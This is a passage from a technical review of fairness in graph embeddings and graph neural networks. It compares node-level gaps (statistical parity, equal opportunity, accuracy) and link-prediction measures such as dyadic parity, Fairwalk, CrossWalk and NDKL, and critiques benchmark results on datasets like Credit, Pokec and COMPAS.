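An embedding can pass both tests and be useless. If every node gets a random vector from the same distribution, neither measure finds a difference beyond sampling error. (That error can be considerable. With 100 majority and 20 minority nodes, W would average about 0.3 standard deviations in each dimension, so it is worth repeating the calculation with shuffled group labels.)

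Researchers who use these measures should also check how useful the vectors are. Palowitch and Perozzi, for example, report that MONET's vectors were at least 8.5 times as good as random ones at retrieving related films.

Usefulness also has to be measured separately for each group, because an average can hide a disparity. Suppose an embedding keeps the majority's vectors but gives each minority node a slightly altered copy of a random majority node's vector. The two groups' distributions match, so the embedding passes both tests. Majority members still get good suggestions, while each minority member gets suggestions meant for somebody else. Average accuracy could stay fairly high, because the majority makes up five sixths of the network.

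### Hiding groups and preserving communities

In a homophilous network, an embedding can fail both tests because it captures the network's structure well. Suppose each node's ten nearest vectors in the example network belong to its ten neighbours. A majority node has one minority neighbour and a minority node has five, so anyone who knows the neighbours' groups can always identify the node's own group. The simple embedding in Chuang and Chaintreau's theory also fails completely, because the two groups' vectors point in opposite directions.

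Deleting the attribute from the data does not stop people from inferring it. Song and Palanisamy (2026), in *Taipan*, infer deleted attributes from homophilous links and the remaining features. *Say No to the Discrimination* (2020) relies on such inference, using one GNN to estimate missing attributes so that another can be trained to hide them.

Hiding group membership can also harm the minority more than the majority. Suppose group membership is the only pattern in the example network's links, and a recommender picks ten people for each user. It picks from the user's own group if it can use group membership, and from the whole network otherwise.

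| User | Real contacts among ten, groups visible | Real contacts among ten, groups hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Minority | 2.63 | 0.84 |

The minority loses two thirds of its correct suggestions, and the majority loses 8%. The results are now equal, but only because the minority lost its advantage. That loss might be acceptable in a hiring tool if it means ignoring ethnicity, but for the language-school user, it removes the information the system would have used to find her friends.

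One answer is to let each user decide whether the system ignores her language, as Bose and Hamilton's filters do. Bose and Hamilton warn that this may create new inequalities if some groups make such requests more often than others, for example if women ask more often than men.

### Removing only what the groups explain

Buyl and De Bie offer a more selective method, DeBayes. It combines the vectors with a prior, an estimate of each link's probability made without the vectors. During training, the prior accounts for how many neighbours each node has in each group. Encoding group membership in the vectors would therefore add little, and they can represent the remaining structure, such as which members of a group know one another.

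For predictions, DeBayes replaces this prior with one based only on the nodes' degrees. Suppose two nodes in the example network have vectors close enough to triple the odds of a link.

| Pair | Prior with groups | Prediction | Prior with degrees only | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the majority | 0.091 | 0.23 | 0.084 | 0.22 |
| Both in the minority | 0.263 | 0.52 | 0.084 | 0.22 |

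The second prior removes the minority's higher density from the prediction but keeps the evidence about these two people. Unlike adding noise, switching priors leaves the vectors useful. An engineer who wants to preserve the minority's density can return to the first prior without retraining.

On a smaller MovieLens dataset, neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier could predict gender, age or occupation from DeBayes's vectors much better than chance, and link prediction lost little accuracy. On a network of 3,980 computer scientists, a non-linear classifier could still predict which continent they worked on, probably because co-authors often work on the same continent, so vectors that place co-authors together also reveal the continent. Bose and Hamilton's method hid the continents better there, but its link predictions became much less accurate.

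Even where both methods made gender almost unpredictable from the embeddings, their link predictions differed more by gender than random predictions did. DeBayes's predictions depend on its prior as well as its vectors, so Buyl and De Bie also measure fairness in the predictions themselves.

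## Measuring disparity in predictions about nodes

Decisions based on vectors that don't reveal group membership can still be unequal, so researchers also compare the decisions across groups. They usually study node classification with a yes-or-no label, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Three measures of the gap between groups are common, and each can give a different result for the same predictions.

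### Three gaps and three complaints

Suppose the 120 people in the example network use a job site that shows an engineering job to everyone its GNN predicts is qualified.

| Group | Qualified, sees the job | Qualified, misses it | Unqualified, sees the job | Unqualified, misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Minority | 4 | 1 | 2 | 13 |

Write ŷ for the prediction, y for the true label, and P₀ and P₁ for shares within the two groups. The statistical parity gap compares how often each group receives the positive prediction. The equal opportunity gap compares true positive rates, so it looks only at people whose true label is positive. The accuracy gap compares how often the predictions are right:

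$$\Delta_{SP} = \big|P_0(\hat{y}=1) - P_1(\hat{y}=1)\big|$$
$$\Delta_{EO} = \big|P_0(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1) - P_1(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1)\big|$$
$$\Delta_{acc} = \big|P_0(\hat{y}=y) - P_1(\hat{y}=y)\big|$$

| Measure | Majority | Minority | Gap | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the job | 60/100 = 60% | 6/20 = 30% | 30 points | Minority |
| Qualified people who see the job | 48/60 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% | 0 | Neither |
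| Correct predictions | 76/100 = 76% | 17/20 = 85% | 9 points | Majority |

A minority member could object that people like her see the job half as often as majority members do, which is the disparity that the statistical parity gap measures. The equal opportunity gap measures whether the site overlooks qualified people in her group more often, and it is zero. The accuracy gap measures whether the site makes more mistakes about one group, and here it makes more about the majority.

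The verdicts differ mainly because 60% of the majority are qualified but only 25% of the minority, so even a perfect classifier would have a statistical parity gap of 35 points. Removing that gap can create an equal opportunity gap. If the site ranked everyone perfectly and showed the job to the top half of each group, it would reach all five qualified minority members but only 50 of the 60 qualified majority members, a gap of 17 points. Whether the 35 points are a problem depends on why the labels differ between the groups. Someone who thinks past exclusion kept minority members from qualifying has a reason to prefer statistical parity, because equal opportunity takes the labels as given.

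All three formulas use absolute values, so a published gap doesn't show which group has the lower rate. It is better to report each group's rate as well.

With more than two groups, the usual gap is the largest rate minus the smallest. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, define the gap in a model's performance the same way. This gap depends only on the highest and lowest rates. Four groups with positive rates of 60%, 58%, 57% and 30% have a gap of 30 points, as do four with rates of 60%, 30%, 30% and 30%, even though three groups are far behind in the second case and only one in the first. Adding a group can never reduce the gap, and small groups tend to inflate it because their rates are noisy.

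### Predicting "positive" for everyone

If the job site showed the job to all 120 people, both groups would have a positive rate and a true positive rate of 100%. The first two gaps would be zero, even though the site would no longer be choosing among people. Accuracy would be 60% for the majority and 25% for the minority. This gap would reveal a problem, but only because a larger share of the majority is qualified. The false positive rate, the share of unqualified people who see the job, would also be 100% for both groups, so the failure would show only in how high that rate is.

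Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *FairGSE* that several methods designed for fairness come close to this. Their clearest case is Credit, a network of 30,000 credit card customers with age as the sensitive attribute. They compared a plain graph convolutional network with seven fairness-aware methods and their own, FairGSE. The seven include EDITS, which edits the data before training; DAB-GNN, which uses the Wasserstein distance to keep representations similar; and FairSIN, which tries to neutralise group information using estimated features of neighbours from the other group.

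| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph convolutional network | 75.7% | 46.0% | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| EDITS | 73.4% | 42.7% | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0% | 78.4% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| FairSIN | 77.9% | 99.8% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| FairGSE | 75.1% | 41.5% | 5.1 | 3.4 |

The paper's introduction describes the positives as defaulters, but 78% of the customers have the positive label, which suggests that the label means paying on time. If so, a false positive is a defaulter who was predicted to pay on time, and FairSIN predicted this for nearly all defaulters.

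Accuracy does not reveal this, because a model that approves every customer is right 78% of the time. FairSIN also had the best F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positives the model finds, but its score of 87.6% is the same as that from approving everyone. The AUC for telling payers from defaulters was 0.72 for FairSIN and 0.74 for the plain network, so FairSIN's scores still contained most of the information about who would pay. A higher threshold for approval would lower the false positive rate, but would probably widen the gaps.

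FairGSE changes the weights of existing links so as to raise a quantity called two-dimensional structural entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i \sum_{v \in V_i} \frac{d_v}{D}\log_2\frac{d_v}{D_i} \;-\; \sum_i \frac{g_i}{D}\log_2\frac{D_i}{D}$$

Here d_v is the degree of node v, D_i is the total degree of group i, D is the total degree of the network, and g_i is the total weight of the links leaving group i. The first term grows as degrees within each group become more even, and the second grows as more link weight runs between groups. In the example network, H is 6.26 + 0.24 = 6.49 bits. During training, a second objective keeps each node's vector close to the one it would get from a reference network, which starts as the original and moves slowly towards the reweighted version. This prevents the reweighting from destroying useful structure.

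Ye and colleagues also prove that both gaps are at most √(2(H_max − H)), but this bound is too loose to guarantee anything in ordinary cases, so the evidence for FairGSE comes from the experiments. By their formula, H_max is 7.56 for the example network, which makes the bound 146 percentage points, although a gap cannot exceed 100. No reweighting could bring the bound below 114 points, because H cannot exceed log₂ 120, or 6.91.

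On Credit, FairGSE cut the statistical parity gap by about two thirds. Its false positive rate was 4.5 points below the plain network's, but the plain network's rate had a standard deviation of 11 points. The paper's headline claim of a 39% lower false positive rate matches a single comparison on the Pokec-n social network, where FairGSE's rate was 18.5% and FairVGNN's was 30.4%. Two other fairness-aware methods had almost the same rate as FairGSE on that network (19.0% and 19.1%).

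About half of the people in Pokec-n have the positive label, and no method's false positive rate exceeded 33% there. Giving everyone the positive label seems to be a risk mainly when one label dominates, though FairVGNN's false positive rate averaged 59% on Pokec-z, another fairly balanced network.

### How FairGNN and NIFTY try to lower the gaps

FairGNN and NIFTY appear in most comparisons of fair methods. *Say No to the Discrimination* introduces FairGNN, which uses one GNN to estimate missing sensitive attributes and trains another to predict the label while keeping an adversary from recovering the sensitive attribute from its vectors. If the vectors kept no trace of the attribute, the statistical parity gap would be zero. Equal opportunity could still be violated, as in the example of the site that showed the job to half of each group.

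NIFTY makes a copy of the data in which only the recorded sensitive attribute is flipped, so a woman becomes a man with the same job, interests and friends. An extra term in the loss penalises the model if her vector differs between the two versions, and the method also encourages vectors to stay stable under other small changes to the data. NIFTY aims for counterfactual fairness, which means that the prediction would have been the same if she had belonged to the other group. But if her gender influenced her job and friendships, flipping the recorded attribute doesn't remove that influence. A model that doesn't use the recorded attribute automatically gives her the same vector in both versions, even if it infers her gender from her neighbours. Meeting the requirement therefore doesn't guarantee that either gap is small.

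### Whether the methods and the network help

Dong and colleagues tested ten methods, seven of them designed to reduce gaps between groups, on seven networks and averaged each result over three runs. The table gives the statistical parity gap in percentage points, with the AUC in brackets, for five of the networks.

| Network | Plain GNN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 10.4 (0.64) | 2.1 (0.69) | 2.5 (0.63) |
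| Pokec-n | 14.7 (0.67) | 8.1 (0.69) | 2.4 (0.67) |
| German | 32.4 (0.67) | 14.2 (0.53) | 0.3 (0.63) |
| Credit | 20.6 (0.63) | 2.5 (0.57) | 12.5 (0.62) |
| Recidivism | 8.5 (0.85) | 7.5 (0.93) | 7.9 (0.86) |

NIFTY had a smaller gap than the plain GNN on all seven networks, and FairGNN did on the six where it did not run out of memory. Narrowing the gap did not always make predictions worse. On Pokec-z, FairGNN also ranked people better than the plain GNN did. But on German, a network of 1,000 bank clients, FairGNN's AUC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

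FairWalk and CrossWalk, two variants of DeepWalk that change how random walks move within and between groups, often had the smallest gaps. On German, CrossWalk's gap was 0.35 points, but this is little achievement because its AUC was only 0.51, and a model that guesses at random also treats both groups alike. Dong and colleagues ranked the methods on statistical parity, equal opportunity and the gap in performance, and concluded that it is hard for one method to do well on all three. FairWalk and CrossWalk led on the first two measures, but some GNN-based methods, including FairGNN, did clearly better on the gap in performance, which no method in the benchmark explicitly optimises.

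That comparison does not show whether a GNN was the right starting point. In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) added an ordinary neural network that uses each person's features but no links. The table gives accuracy followed by the statistical parity gap.

| Network | No links | Plain graph convolutional network | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
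| German | 71.4%, 7.3 | 71.5%, 36.7 | 69.8%, 1.8 | 70.4%, 4.8 |
| Recidivism | 88.1%, 0.8 | 84.5%, 7.4 | 84.5%, 7.3 | 77.7%, 5.0 |
| Credit | 76.9%, 2.3 | 73.6%, 11.5 | 73.4%, 4.4 | 73.5%, 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2%, 2.8 | 69.4%, 4.8 | 66.0%, 2.4 | 64.5%, 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4%, 6.6 | 70.2%, 7.8 | 65.7%, 5.8 | 65.6%, 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3%, 4.0 | 72.0%, 2.0 | 70.3%, 1.9 | 62.4%, 6.2 |

The first three networks link people by similarity, so the links add little information beyond the features. On Recidivism, ignoring the links gave the best accuracy and the smallest statistical parity gap, while the equal opportunity gap was about the same for all four models (4.2 to 4.5 points). On such data, a method that reduces a GNN's gap is fixing a problem that was largely caused by choosing a GNN.

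The other three networks contain real social ties, and their links raised accuracy by three to five points. But on both Pokec networks, FairGNN and NIFTY lost most or all of this gain. FairGNN's result on Pokec-z was almost the same as the result of the model without links. NBA, a network of 403 basketball players, is the only one of the six where FairGNN kept much of the gain in accuracy without a larger gap.

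The link-free model's gap on Credit was probably small because the model approved every customer in most runs. The gap had a mean of 2.26 points and a standard deviation of 4.51. Five runs would produce these figures if four had no gap and one had a gap of 11.3 points. The equal opportunity gap fits the same pattern, and so do accuracy and F1, if those four runs scored what a model gets by approving everyone. The link-free model's advantage on Credit is therefore not good evidence against using links. The result on Recidivism is more convincing, because a model can't reach 88% accuracy there by making the same prediction for everyone.

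The rule for choosing which version of a model to test may have contributed. Training makes many passes through the data, and the researcher keeps the model from one of them. Qian and colleagues consider only passes whose accuracy, AUC and F1 come within 5 to 10% of their best values, then pick the one with the smallest sum of the two gaps. On Credit, a model that approves everyone has high accuracy and F1, can still have a good AUC, and has gaps of zero, so the rule would select it.

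They introduced their rule because earlier studies had used inconsistent ones. When they trained NIFTY on German and varied only the selection rule, they got:

| Selection rule | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps, given acceptable accuracy and AUC | 69.2% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Lowest error on validation data | 69.2% | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Highest AUC on validation data | 61.6% | 5.6 | 1.0 |

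The first two rules led to the same accuracy, but the gap under one was three times the gap under the other. The original NIFTY experiments used the second rule for NIFTY and the third for FairGNN, so part of any difference between the two methods' results could have come from using different rules.

### Results from 2026

Newer experiments are less favourable to FairGNN and NIFTY than the 2024 benchmark was. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* compares them with a plain graph convolutional network on five datasets, averaging ten runs. FairGNN had a larger statistical parity gap than the plain network on three of the datasets, and NIFTY did on two. Both greatly reduced the gap on Income, a graph built from census records, but FairGNN's accuracy there was 46%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

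The paper's own method, SF-GNN, weakens or drops a link between two members of the same group if either is well connected or the link is part of a triangle. It also penalizes the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. On the NBA dataset, it reduced the gap from 9.5 to 2.3 points and raised accuracy from 63% to 72%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the penalty. Without it, SF-GNN's gap rose from 3.4 to 21.8 points on Income and from 1.5 to 8.9 on Credit. When the researchers kept the penalty but filtered the same number of links at random, the gap was slightly smaller than with targeted filtering on all of the five datasets except NBA, where it was 7.4 points. These results only weakly support the idea that the bias comes from particular links.

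A penalty on the difference between the groups' average probabilities can also be zero when their decisions differ. Suppose every majority member has a predicted probability of 0.6, while half of the minority have 0.2 and the other half have 1. Both averages are 0.6, so there is no penalty. But with a threshold of 0.5, everyone in the majority gets the positive prediction, while only half of the minority do.

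In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) compared GNNs with methods that ignore links. One of their datasets, COMPAS, has records of 6,172 criminal offenders. The label is whether a person reoffended within two years, the sensitive attribute is race, and each person is linked to the ten most similar people.

| Model | Uses links | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap | Standard deviation of the gap |
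|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph convolutional network | Yes | 65.9% | 30.0 | 2.0 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 62.7% | 48.5 | 17.7 |
| FairGNN | Yes | 66.9% | 13.0 | 3.1 |
| NIFTY | Yes | 51.6% | 39.6 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 67.0% | 20.4 | 4.3 |
| Reweighting | No | 69.0% | 11.3 | 3.3 |

FairGNN more than halved the plain network's gap without losing accuracy, but NIFTY did worse on both measures. Reweighting, an older method that changes how much weight each training example gets, did at least as well as FairGNN even though it used no links. This agrees with Qian and colleagues' finding that links built from similar features add little.

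COMPAS also shows why the meaning of "positive" matters. A positive prediction is that a person will reoffend, so the equal opportunity gap compares how often the model correctly identifies actual reoffenders in each group. Someone who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

The same study found that most models gave everyone in the German dataset the most common label. FairGNN and NIFTY both had a statistical parity gap of exactly zero and an accuracy of 71.2%, so they would appear perfectly fair in a table that reported only gaps.

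### How much the figures vary

The same model can have very different gaps in different studies. These are the statistical parity gaps of a plain graph convolutional network on datasets with the same names:

| Study | Pokec-n | Credit | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 14.7 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| Qian and colleagues | 7.8 | 11.5 | 36.7 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1.7 | 14.6 | Not tested |
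| *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* | 1.6 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

On Pokec-n, the largest gap is nine times the smallest. That difference is larger than most of the improvements reported for fair methods. Some of the difference comes from the data, because datasets with the same name may have different links. Credit has about 1.4 million links in Qian and colleagues' version and 137,000 in the version used to test SF-GNN. Differences in labels, settings and selection rules may account for the rest. A method's gap is therefore informative only when compared with a baseline from the same experiment.

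Results can also vary within a single study. In the COMPAS table, the gap comes from one final run, but the standard deviations come from cross-validation, in which Pérez-Peralta and colleagues divided the training data into five parts and held out each in turn. The standard deviations therefore measure how much the gap changes with the training data, and only indirectly indicate how much it might change in another final run. For GraphSAGE, the standard deviation is 17.7 points, slightly larger than the difference between the plain network and FairGNN.

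The paper's two sets of COMPAS results are a more direct sign of instability. Gen-FSP, one of its new methods, dampens patterns in the network that correlate with race. Its gap is 10.5 points in one set and 29.5 in the other, although its accuracy is about 65.7% in both. The first gap would make it fairer than FairGNN, and the second would make it no fairer than a plain graph convolutional network. The discrepancy, whatever its cause, is far larger than the two or three points that chance in the test sample would typically produce.

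More runs would make it easier to detect differences between methods. Dong and colleagues used three runs, and the SF-GNN experiments used ten. If repeated runs varied as much as NIFTY's gap did in cross-validation, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points at the 5% significance level would require about 37 runs of each method.

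## Measuring disparity in predicted links

A predicted link concerns two people, who may belong to different groups, so comparing predictions by group is less direct than it is for loan repayment, where each prediction concerns one person. In the example network, a pair can consist of two majority members, two minority members or one of each, and an analyst has to decide how to compare these three kinds of pair. The direction of a suggestion can also matter, because suggesting a minority member to a majority user makes the minority member more visible, while suggesting a majority member to a minority user changes whom the minority user sees.

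### The dyadic parity gap

The usual measure reduces the three kinds of pair to two. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Dyadic Fairness*, compare the average score of pairs within groups with the average score of pairs across groups:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(u,v) \mid S(u)=S(v)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(u,v) \mid S(u)\neq S(v)\big]\Big|$$

Here g is the predicted score and S(u) is the group of node u. The concern is that a recommender that keeps suggesting people of a user's own religion or ethnicity may gradually segregate the groups.

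An accurate predictor will normally have a gap. In the example network, 500 of the 5,140 pairs within groups are linked (9.7%), compared with 100 of the 2,000 pairs across groups (5%). A predictor that gave each kind of pair its true probability would therefore have a gap of 4.7 percentage points.

If the scores are inner products, the gap is at most the distance between the two groups' average vectors times the length of the longest vector. Giving both groups the same average vector is therefore enough to remove it. Li and colleagues' method, FairAdj, alternates between training a GNN to predict links and changing the weights of existing links to shrink the gap directly, without adding any links. On a university friendship network of 4,018 people, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the gap fell from 2.2 to 1.5 points and the AUC from 87.6% to 87.0%. The gap was already small because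 two people of the same gender were only 1.19 times as likely to be friends as a man and a woman.

### A zero gap with no minority links

Suppose a predictor gives these scores in the example network:

| Pairs of nodes | Number of pairs | Share that have a link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the majority | 4,950 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| Both in the minority | 190 | 0.263 | 0 |
| One in each group | 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.0963 |

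The average score within groups is 4,950 × 0.10 / 5,140 = 0.0963, the same as across groups, so the dyadic parity gap is zero. Yet the predictor would never suggest one minority member to another, even though these pairs are the most likely to know each other. Raising the scores of all 190 minority pairs from 0 to 1 would increase the within-group average by only 3.7 points. The number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size, so a majority five times as large as the minority has about 25 times as much weight in that average.

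A model that gives each node one vector and scores links by plain inner products cannot produce exactly this pattern. If the average score within the minority were zero, the minority's average vector would be zero, and so would the average score across groups. But the opposite error is possible, and it is the one to expect under the theory that minority links are overpredicted. If the minority's average vector points the same way as the majority's and is 25 times as long, the average scores within the majority, across groups and within the minority are in the ratio 1 : 25 : 625, and the gap is again zero. Making the average vectors equal would rule out both patterns, but shrinking the gap alone does not.

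A predictor can also give within-group and cross-group pairs equal average scores but have very unequal errors. ICLR Blog Track's *On Dyadic Fairness* (2022), a critique of the paper of the same name, describes a predictor that is accurate within groups and guesses at random between them. In the example network, it might suggest all 500 real within-group links and a random 195 of the 2,000 cross-group pairs. It would then suggest about 9.7% of each kind of pair, so the gap would be almost zero, but only about ten of the 195 cross-group suggestions would be real contacts. Li and colleagues therefore also compare error rates. On the university network, FairAdj reduced the largest difference in false negative rates from 7.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

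### A separate penalty for each group

Kose and Shen (2024), in *FairWire*, extend the analysis to more than two groups and add a penalty to the training loss. For group k, with n_k of the network's N nodes, the penalty is

$$\left|\frac{w_k}{n_k} - \frac{x_k}{N-n_k}\right|$$

where x_k is the predicted number of links leaving the group and w_k is the predicted number of link ends on links inside it. The total is the sum over all groups. In the counterexample, the majority contributes |9.9 − 9.6| = 0.3 and the minority |0 − 1.9| = 1.9, so the penalty picks up the missing minority links that the dyadic gap overlooks.

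However, the penalty is zero only if each group's links are divided in proportion to the sizes of the groups. A minority node with ten links would then have 1.7 in its own group instead of five. The real example network has a penalty of 8, much higher than the 2.2 for the predictor that erases the minority's links.

Kose and Shen tested the penalty on two citation networks and two networks of products that people buy together. The table gives the AUC followed by the dyadic parity gap, both in percent. FairDrop, an earlier method, randomly removes links during training, at different rates within and across groups.

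| Network | Plain GNN | FairDrop | FairWire's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 94.4, 27.0 | 94.1, 7.9 | 92.2, 4.8 |
| CiteSeer | 96.2, 27.4 | 95.9, 13.8 | 96.0, 8.6 |
| Amazon Photo | 97.0, 32.7 | 95.4, 28.6 | 94.9, 24.6 |
| Amazon Computer | 96.1, 23.7 | 95.6, 21.3 | 93.9, 15.4 |

(For the two Amazon networks, the last column uses the stronger of two settings. With a weaker penalty, the AUC hardly changed, but the gap fell by only three to five points.)

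The penalty clearly reduces the gap, often with little loss in predictive performance. But the "sensitive groups" here are article topics and product categories. Li and colleagues calculate that two papers on the same topic in Cora are about 20 times as likely to be linked as two papers on different topics, and a predictor that uses this fact treats no one unfairly. These results are therefore weak evidence about how the method would affect people.

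### Parity over pairs of groups and equality of representation

Rahman, Surma and colleagues, in *Fairwalk*, keep every combination of groups separate, including the two directions of a cross-group suggestion. Two groups thus give four combinations. Let P_ij be the share of possible suggestions of a member of group j to a member of group i that the system actually makes, and let N_ij be their number. The paper proposes three figures, all of which should be as close to zero as possible:

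$$\mathrm{Var}(P_{ij}), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(N_{ij}), \qquad \frac{1}{m} - \text{average share of group } z \text{ in users' lists}$$

The first is statistical parity over pairs of groups. The other two measure equality of representation, one across the whole network and the other in users' lists. Here, m is the number of groups.

Statistical parity over pairs does register a disparity in the counterexample, because one of the four rates is zero and the standard deviation of the rates is 4.2 points. But the standard deviation would be 8.8 points if the system reproduced the true link probabilities, because the measure counts the minority's high density as a disparity. This measure therefore also ranks the predictor that erases the minority's links as fairer than one that reproduces the true probabilities.

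Equality of representation across the network requires each group to make up an equal share of suggestions, regardless of its size. If every user gets ten suggestions, the most even division is five majority and five minority members in every list. Each minority member would then appear in 30 lists and each majority member in six.

The measure based on users' lists has a different weakness. When all lists are the same length, it depends only on how often minority members are suggested, not on who sees them. Suppose majority users see one minority member among their ten suggestions and minority users see five, as in the existing links. The minority's average share is then (100 × 10% + 20 × 50%)/120 = 16.7%, which is 33.3 percentage points below one half. If the recommender separated the groups completely, so that majority users saw no minority members and minority users saw only minority members,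 the average share would still be 16.7%.

### Fairwalk's change to the random walk

Fairwalk is a version of node2vec with a different rule for the next step. The walk first picks one of the groups present among the current node's neighbours, each with equal probability, and then picks a random neighbour from that group. (The resulting vectors can also be used to look for communities, although friend recommendation was the original purpose.)

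In the example network, a majority node has nine majority neighbours and one minority neighbour, so the chance of crossing to the other group rises from 0.1 to 0.5. For a minority node it stays at 0.5. The next node's group therefore no longer depends on the current node's group, so co-occurrence in the walks no longer provides information about group membership. Minority nodes also account for half of all visits in a long walk instead of a sixth, which gives training more data about them. However, the walks distort the pattern of friendships, because a majority member's one minority friend now gets half of the next steps, while each of the nine other friends gets about 6%.

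Rahman and colleagues tested the method on 2016 Instagram data from 82,607 users in Los Angeles and 53,902 in London. Two users were linked if they followed each other. Software inferred each user's gender and race from a profile picture, and the researchers kept only users for whom its confidence in the first choice was at least 20 points higher than in the second. The group labels are therefore predictions too, and the data exclude people whom the software classified less confidently.

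| Reduction compared with node2vec | Los Angeles, gender | Los Angeles, race | London, gender | London, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of recommendation rates | 61% | 68% | 91% | 61% |
| Variance of numbers of recommendations | 36% | 23% | 26% | 21% |

Because these are variances, a 61% reduction means the standard deviation fell by only 38%. The 91% also looks too high, since the variances printed in the paper imply about 82%. Ordinary node2vec mostly copied the existing imbalance. For gender in Los Angeles, the shortfall from an equal share was 0.104 in users' existing friendships, 0.103 in node2vec's suggestions and 0.068 in Fairwalk's. In London, however, node2vec increased the gender shortfall from 0.097 to 0.112, while Fairwalk reduced it only slightly, to 0.095.

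Fairwalk had lower precision and recall than node2vec for every number of recommendations, with the largest losses for race, though the paper plots these results without giving the numbers. Rahman and colleagues consider some loss unsurprising, because a system scores better on the test by predicting friendships that formed in an already biased network. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that people would have been better off without the friendships Fairwalk missed.

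Fairwalk also doesn't reliably improve other measures. In Li and colleagues' university network, Fairwalk's dyadic parity gap was 2.79 points, compared with 2.75 for node2vec. Choosing the gender first changes little when people's friends are already split fairly evenly between men and women.

### CrossWalk and people far from a group boundary

Fairwalk has no effect on a step from a node whose neighbours all belong to its own group. *CrossWalk* (Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small group in which only one member knows anyone outside it. A Fairwalk walk that starts elsewhere in the group behaves like an ordinary random walk until it reaches that member.

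CrossWalk steers random walks towards nodes that are close to other groups. It first runs ordinary random walks from every node v and records m(v), the share of visited nodes that belong to groups other than v's. It then reweights v's links. Links to v's own group get a total weight of 1 − α, and links to other groups get a total of α, divided equally among the groups present. Within each group's share, a neighbour u's weight is proportional to m(u)^p. If two neighbours in v's own group have m = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the walk is twice as likely to step to the first when p = 1 and four times as likely when p = 2.

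The right α depends on the network. In the example network, all members of a group have the same m on average, so p makes no difference. There, α = 0.5 gives the same walks as Fairwalk. With α = 0.3, the majority's chance of crossing rises from 0.1 to 0.3, but the minority's falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that an α below the existing share of cross-group neighbours reduces crossing, and recommend larger values for networks with more links between groups.

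They measure disparity as the variance in accuracy across kinds of link. A perfect predictor has no disparity on this measure, so it does not demand more cross-group links than exist. The link prediction tests used two networks:

- Facebook friendships among students at Rice University, with 344 students aged 20 and 97 aged 18 or 19.
- A Twitter network of 2,598 politically neutral users, 782 liberals and 180 conservatives.

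In both, CrossWalk had less disparity than Fairwalk, with what the paper calls a slight decrease in accuracy. Again, the results appear only as plots. The Twitter result is less certain than an average of five runs might suggest, because the network has only 74 links between conservatives. Each test used 10% of these links and an equal number of unlinked pairs. Accuracy for this kind of link is therefore measured on about 14 pairs per run, and one more mistake lowers it by about seven percentage points.

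### The order of the suggestions

People mostly look at the top of a list, but average scores do not show which pairs are there. In the counterexample, the scores 0.10 and 0.0963 are nearly equal, yet a single ranking of all pairs would put all 4,950 majority pairs ahead of every cross-group pair. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, object to the dyadic gap both because it merges different kinds of pair and because it ignores their order. They propose a measure from research on fair rankings, normalized discounted KL divergence (NDKL):

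$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\sum_{j}\hat\pi_{k,j}\,\log\frac{\hat\pi_{k,j}}{\pi_j}$$

Here π_j is the share of the network's links of kind j, and π̂_{k,j} is that kind's share of the first k pairs in the ranking. The inner sum is zero if the two sets of shares are equal. The weight 1/log₂(k + 1) falls from 1 at the first position to 0.29 at the tenth, and Z is the sum of the weights.

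In the example network, the target shares are 75% majority pairs, 8.3% minority pairs and 16.7% cross-group pairs. Apart from small effects at the first few positions, different rankings score as follows:

| Pairs in the ranking | NDKL |
|---|---|
| Same shares as the existing links | 0 |
| No minority pairs, the rest in proportion | 0.09 |
| Majority pairs only | 0.29 |
| Cross-group pairs only | 1.79 |
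| Minority pairs only | 2.48 |

NDKL detects the counterexample, which scores 0.29, but it penalizes leaving out minority pairs much less than filling the list with them. A list with no minority pairs scores just 0.09, while a list of only minority pairs scores almost 30 times as much. The smaller a group's share of links in the target, the less its omission raises the score.

Mattos and colleagues also propose MORAL, which trains a separate link predictor for each kind of pair and then builds the ranking one position at a time. At each position, it chooses the kind of pair that brings the shares closest to the target and adds the highest-scoring remaining pair of that kind. In the example network, about nine of every twelve positions would go to majority pairs, two to cross-group pairs and one to a minority pair. On six networks, MORAL had the lowest NDKL of the methods compared, and between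 80% and 100% of its top 1,000 pairs were real links.

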